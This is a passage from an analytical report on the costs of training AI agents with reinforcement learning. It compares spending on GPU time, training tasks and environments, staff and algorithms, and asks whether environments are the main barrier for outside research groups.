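| Buying the free tasks, or getting the bought ones free | +$200,000 to +$2 million (1,000 tasks) | +$160,000 to +$1.6 million (800 tasks) | −$400,000 to −$4 million |

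Larger rollout groups are cheap for the coding agent because its 64 GPUs have room for more rollouts. Doubling the group size would mostly add sandbox time, although weight updates would also take longer. On the eight-GPU version, larger groups would also increase the GPU bill.

For the terminal agent, about $49,000 of the difference between the totals comes from the choice of recipe, including the different numbers of extra runs, and $36,000 comes from staff time. The coding agent's total depends most on the number of steps. Ten times as many would add $111,000 to $427,000 with the official set-up, assuming the extra runs were equally long. The office agent's total depends most on the price of a task.

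Research groups also have to budget for ablations and other extra experiments. He et al. used about 13,000 GPU-hours for experiments added in a later version of their paper, and at $3.49 per GPU-hour that compute would cost about $45,000. Repeating the office agent's run for an ablation would cost $12,000 to $161,000. Mercor avoided that expense by running its ablations on the smaller model, which used 6 machines instead of 20.

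If the tasks had to be bought, they would be the largest expense in all three projects, even at $200 each. With free tasks, the office project would cost $111,000 to $683,000. Its largest expense would then be staff in the low case and GPU time, including the extra runs, in the high case.

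## Whether environments are the main barrier

Tasks cost nothing in the two smaller budgets, but in the office project they cost more than three times as much as everything else combined. Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck for AI training in general. Whether this is true for an outside group depends on the kind of task and on what counts as a barrier.

### Two tests of a barrier

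One test looks for the input whose next dollar would add most to performance. If *S* is the trained model's score and *x*ᵢ is the money a group spends on input *i*, that is the input with the largest value of

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The other test is whether the project could proceed without a given input. Every project needs GPUs, tasks, graders and people, so this test is informative only when a group can't get one of them at a price it can afford.

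The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a start-up has $5,000 left and wants to train an agent to use a product that would cost $20,000 to copy. A quarter of a replica is useless, so the next dollar spent on environments adds nothing, and by the first test the start-up should spend its money on something else. By the second test, the missing replica is the only barrier.

A shortage of environments can also mean several things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes quantity (more data of a kind the developer already has), quality (harder or better versions of it) and coverage (skills missing from the data). A group with 30,000 Python bug-fixing tasks has enough quantity, but it may lack tasks with sound graders, and it has no coverage of contract law.

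### Why good tasks are scarce

Barber and Denain cite AI researcher Kevin Lu's argument that scaling environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. Kourabi and Patel explain that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but RL has no comparable ready-made supply, so people have to construct most of its tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies have bought failed start-ups for their private code repositories, which they can turn into training tasks.

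willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, makes a similar case. Mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers gave developers a new source of data, but they are "quickly running dry of hard tasks". Much other knowledge, such as the unwritten habits of a profession, was never on the internet, and a more efficient learning algorithm can't recover data that doesn't exist.

How much this matters depends on how well training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Dwarkesh writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the leading developers are betting that millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill. If that works, an outside group could download a model that already has most of the skill. But Forethought considers generalisation from RL still fairly limited, and the InfiniteWeb agent improved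 on websites but hardly at all on spreadsheets. A group that needs a skill those developers neglected will probably have to find tasks for it.

### The argument that cheap tasks waste compute

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, give a reason to spend more on each task. They expected rollouts to average 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced those tokens at $15 per million, the rate for output from the commercial model Grok 4, and assumed 64 rollouts per task:

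$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

A developer who uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 on compute. Paying only $100 for the task would then be a false economy, because a bad task wastes all that compute.

The arithmetic is correct. With 100,000 tokens per rollout, the average they saw in August 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs, which matches their figure of about $500 for that year.

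The inputs are less certain. The calculation applies the output price to every token, although much of a rollout is tool output that the model only reads. It also uses a retail price, which Erdil and colleagues defend by arguing that a developer could have sold the same computing capacity to customers. An outside group that rents GPUs has no such customers.

Their forecast of rollout length has been accurate for the hardest tasks. Alibaba's 700,000-token rollouts on whole code repositories would cost about $16 each at $3.49 per GPU-hour, or about $260 for a group of 16.

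The step from compute costs to task prices is weaker. Erdil and colleagues argue that compute and task quality are complements, so a developer needs both, and that spending on the two should therefore rise together. That doesn't mean spending should be equal. Suppose performance is proportional to *q*ᵃ*c*ᵇ, where *q* is spending on tasks and *c* is spending on compute. The best division of a fixed budget is then

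$$\frac{q}{c} = \frac{a}{b}$$

If *a* is a tenth of *b*, a developer that spends $2,400 on compute for a task should pay $240 for the task itself. Erdil and colleagues don't estimate either exponent. They also have a commercial interest in the answer, since their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, and the article ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

#### The one-year forecast

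Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. In early 2026, about halfway through that year, Barber and Denain found in interviews that the usual price was $200 to $2,000. The forecast was at or above the top of that range, and later prices haven't become public. In September 2026, Forethought described data companies shifting from crowd workers to credentialed experts. Erdil and colleagues expected a shift in that direction, but it doesn't confirm the price they predicted.

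They also expected leading developers to move away from automatically generated tasks. For code, at least the developers of open-weight models have not done so. Alibaba built more than 800,000 coding tasks with an automated pipeline. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, who expect the leading American companies to use automated pipelines too.

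### How much compute each task receives

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a lower estimate. He put the compute cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. When a commenter linked to the Mechanize article, Greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought it overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. He said that companies also train on many smaller tasks, and that their retail prices can easily be three times what they pay for compute.

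A reader of the same post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objected that $10 to $1,000 was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader assumed 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. But this appears to count every rollout in a run, and a run normally covers many tasks. A single task gets that many rollouts only if the same few tasks come up in every step. The AppWorld run came fairly close, with 2,880 rollouts of each of its 90 tasks.

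The outside projects in the earlier sections spent much less per task than Mechanize assumes. The table shows each project's GPU cost divided by the number of tasks it used. The slime and office rows come from the budgets, since nobody has published the cost of those runs.

| Project | Rollouts per task | GPU cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tmax terminal agent | 32 | $1–$3 |
| slime coding agent | 8 | $7–$18 |
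| 397B office agent | 16–48 | $5–$68 |
| AppWorld agent | 2,880 | $104 |
| Mechanize's forecast for leading developers | 64 | $480 |

For an outside group, the argument about wasted compute therefore leads to the opposite conclusion. In the cheapest version of the office project, the group would pay $200 for a task and then spend $5 on GPU time to train on it. It would probably do better to buy fewer tasks and train on each for longer. Training on 90 tasks produced large gains in the AppWorld run, though that doesn't show how much a few hundred legal or financial tasks would improve a model.

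### Scaling environments, tasks and rollouts separately

He and colleagues tested directly which kind of data helps most. In each experiment, they increased the number of environments, tasks, or rollouts per task-environment pair 32-fold and held the other two fixed. Runs with more environments or tasks used almost the same number of tokens, while runs with more rollouts used proportionally more.

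They converted the success rate *p* on held-out tasks into a loss, *L* = −ln *p*, and fitted a curve for each kind of data:

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

Here *D* is the amount of data, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount. The loss above *L*∞ is removable, and it falls faster when the exponent α is larger. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics and coding problems, the exponent was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated rollouts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes 1 − 2^−0.41, or 25%, of the removable loss. The exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 tested combinations of model, training algorithm and domain.

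"Environment" has an unusual meaning in that first result, because all the mathematics and coding environments were versions of the same Python tool. Some kept variables from one command to the next, and others did not. One cut off the output after 200 characters, so the model had to page through longer results. In the other domains, He and colleagues could separate such structural changes from new worlds, meaning different repositories, applications or websites.

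| What the group doubles | Exponent | Removable loss eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Versions of one Python tool | 0.41 | 25% |
| New structure, where worlds also vary | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Repeated rollouts | 0.11 | 7% |
| New starting content only | 0.07 | 5% |

Adding new worlds helps most, and adding new structure helps about as much as adding new tasks. The comparison that best separates these effects kept the number of software environments at 64 and the compute constant. Spreading the environments over eight repositories instead of one raised the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 18.0% to 26.1%. A group can do the same at no cost by choosing its free tasks from many repositories. He et al. also found that adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments.

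#### From exponents to dollars

The exponents do not include prices. In the study, generating a variation in structure cost $4.10 and generating a task cost 18 cents. He et al. conclude that tasks are the better purchase, because the exponents are similar and the unit price is 23 times lower. But an exponent describes the effect of a percentage increase, so comparing unit prices is not enough. Their standard mathematics and coding set-up has 256 environments and 10,240 tasks, so 1% more environments costs about $10 and 1% more tasks costs about $18. Which to buy also depends on how much further each kind of data can reduce the loss.

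They calculate that buying more new worlds is the best use of each dollar until the full cost of a world exceeds about $40, and they suspect that a repository with working tests costs more than that. Among the pipelines described earlier, SWE-rebench V2 falls below this threshold, at about 50 cents per finished repository for model calls plus around seven hours of machine time, while OpenSWE is above it at about $70. A commissioned website replica, at $20,000, costs 500 times the threshold. However, the threshold comes from a cost model for small models and may not apply to a large one.

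Adding environments also has diminishing returns. In a preliminary test on mathematics and coding, doubling the number of environments from 64 to 128 raised the success rate from 28.1% to 30.4%, but doubling it from 256 to 512 raised the rate only from 31.2% to 31.5%. By the first test of a barrier, environments can matter a great deal to a group with a few dozen but very little to one with several hundred.

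In the same preliminary test, increasing rollouts from 8 per pairing to 32 raised the success rate by only 0.6 points, compared with 16.4 points in the AppWorld run. Pu and colleagues had only 90 tasks, many of them hard for the model, so the extra rollouts may have produced successes that would not have appeared in the first eight. A group with thousands of tasks gets successes from other tasks instead.

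#### How far the results reach

He and colleagues also used their curves to divide a training budget. At their largest budget, the recommended division reached 51.3%, compared with 42.9% for spending nearly everything on repeated rollouts. At the three smallest of their six budgets, the results of different divisions were within about a point of each other.

It is hard to tell which of those budgets resembles a $10,000 project, because the study's basic unit of compute is far too small for the training runs it describes. The study defines the unit as 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which an H100 at peak speed would finish in about 40 minutes.

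The study used about 61,000 GPU-hours but no model larger than 14 billion parameters. It limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens for mathematics and coding and 16,384 for other tasks, while the Nebius software agent could use up to 131,000. The comparison of worlds covers at most 11 repositories. He et al. claim only the order of the exponents, not their exact values, and have no evidence on whether that order holds for tasks that take hours.

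### The case for compute

Developers spend far more on compute than on environments. Barber and Denain compare OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research compute in 2026 with the $1 billion or more that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year. More recent figures for compute are much larger. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports on the company's filing for a stock market listing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These are long-term totals that also cover serving customers, so they can't be compared directly with a year's spending on environments.

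Spending on environments is also hard to isolate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but this covers much more than environments.

Compute can take a large share of spending without being the main barrier. A developer might spend 19 times as much on compute as on environments because compute is worth more to it, or because it can't find more good environments to buy. Greenblatt thinks the second reason is important. He expects spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, partly because an existing industry can supply more compute, while environment builders would struggle to expand as fast. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making enough good tasks limited its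 revenue.

OpenAI's recent models are better evidence for the importance of compute. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. But OpenAI was also buying large amounts of new training data during that period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from tasks. Greenblatt believes that better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so he expects further improvements in environments to continue the existing trend rather than produce a sudden jump.

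When environments are built automatically, part of their cost is compute. GPUs accounted for 97% of OpenSWE's construction bill. Generated environments can still cost much less than the training itself. He et al. used about 3,500 GPU-hours and $2,800 of commercial model calls to generate their data, or about $15,000 in total at $3.49 per GPU-hour. Their training and experiments would cost about $213,000 at the same rate. When experts write the environments, most of the money pays for people.

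### Skilled work and algorithms

The interviews that suggest environments are the main barrier also suggest that expertise is a barrier. Barber and Denain heard that experts are difficult to manage, and one founder told them that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more than machine-learning skill for creating tasks. By this account, money alone won't produce enough good environments, because the work also requires people who can recognise bad ones.

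Training on the finished tasks takes different skills than building them. One founder said developers behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large RL systems are hard to get working. If companies with many engineers have this problem, a team of three will have it too. Only two of the six attempts to repeat public recipes clearly worked, and Mercor's repairs to its harness added six points before any training. The missing skill in those cases was debugging software, which a larger budget for environments would not have supplied.

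A better algorithm can change how much a group gets from its other resources. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL gives poor returns, based on two charts OpenAI published for o1. In those charts, 100 times as much training compute raised a mathematics score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much compute for answering questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training curve was roughly half as steep, so matching the second gain through training would take about 10,000 (100²) times as much compute.

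Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls that estimate uncertain, partly because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. It also cites a study in which an improved recipe, Scaled RL, had more than twice GRPO's slope. If GRPO gained 5 points from each tenfold increase in compute, a recipe with twice the slope would gain 10, and GRPO would need a hundredfold increase to gain as much.

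This matters most to developers that increase their compute tenfold or more. Outside groups work over a much smaller range of compute, where published comparisons show less benefit from changing the algorithm. Only two of the ten alternatives that Zhong and colleagues tested beat GRPO on average, and Mercor found that its choice of algorithm mattered less than its data. Some apparent progress in algorithms may also come from better data. Epoch AI attributes much of the likely improvement in RL to better and more varied tasks, and Forethought makes a similar point about AI training in general.

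A new algorithm could also reduce the need for environments. In *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, Morris (2025) finds building ever more environments messy and complicated. He proposes using RL to train models to predict ordinary web text, so that they learn to reason from the web as well as from mathematics and code. This would probably take far more compute per word than normal pretraining, because the model would have to reason before each prediction. It also wouldn't give an agent practice with tools, so an outside group can't yet rely on it.

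### Which barrier applies to which project

No experiment has compared the effects of spending an extra dollar on compute, environments, skilled work or algorithm research for the same model. The table is therefore a judgement based on the projects and prices in the earlier sections.

| Project | What could stop it | Best use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes and terminal tasks | Nobody with experience of training models | Fixing the harness and graders, then GPU time |
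| Ordinary website tasks | The same | Checking generated sites and their graders |
| Professional work | No suitable tasks, unless the group employs experts | A few hundred good tasks, then more training on them |
| Any task the model almost never solves | No successful rollouts | Rollouts from a stronger model, or easier tasks |
| Work that takes a person days | No suitable tasks, and too little GPU time | Unknown |

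For ordinary coding agents, a shortage of environments no longer convincingly explains a failed project. OpenSWE alone offers 45,320 tasks, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek extracted from GitHub for V3.2. Many of the free tasks have faults, but finding and removing them takes skilled people. A group with a working system and a large enough set of varied tasks will usually gain more from a longer training run than from building more environments.

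In professional work, whether environments are the main barrier depends on the group. A university computer science department that wants to train a legal agent lacks both the tasks and the people who could judge them, and commissioning a set of tasks might cost more than its whole grant. A law firm can write its own tasks, but it may have nobody who can find out why a training run has stalled, so its barrier is engineering skill.

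The claim that environments are the main barrier fits leading developers better than it fits most outside groups, because leading developers have the engineers and the compute and have already used most of the easy tasks. Even for them, the public evidence for the claim is mainly interviews with people who make, sell or buy environments.

Longer tasks are harder to find and take more compute to train on. The free collections contain almost no tasks that would take a person days. At the cost per rollout of Alibaba's run, training once on each of 1,000 whole-repository tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, would cost about $260,000 in GPU time. A smaller model would cost less per rollout but would also succeed less often. For tasks this long, Mechanize's argument begins to apply to outside groups too, because a $200 task no longer costs more than the compute spent on it.
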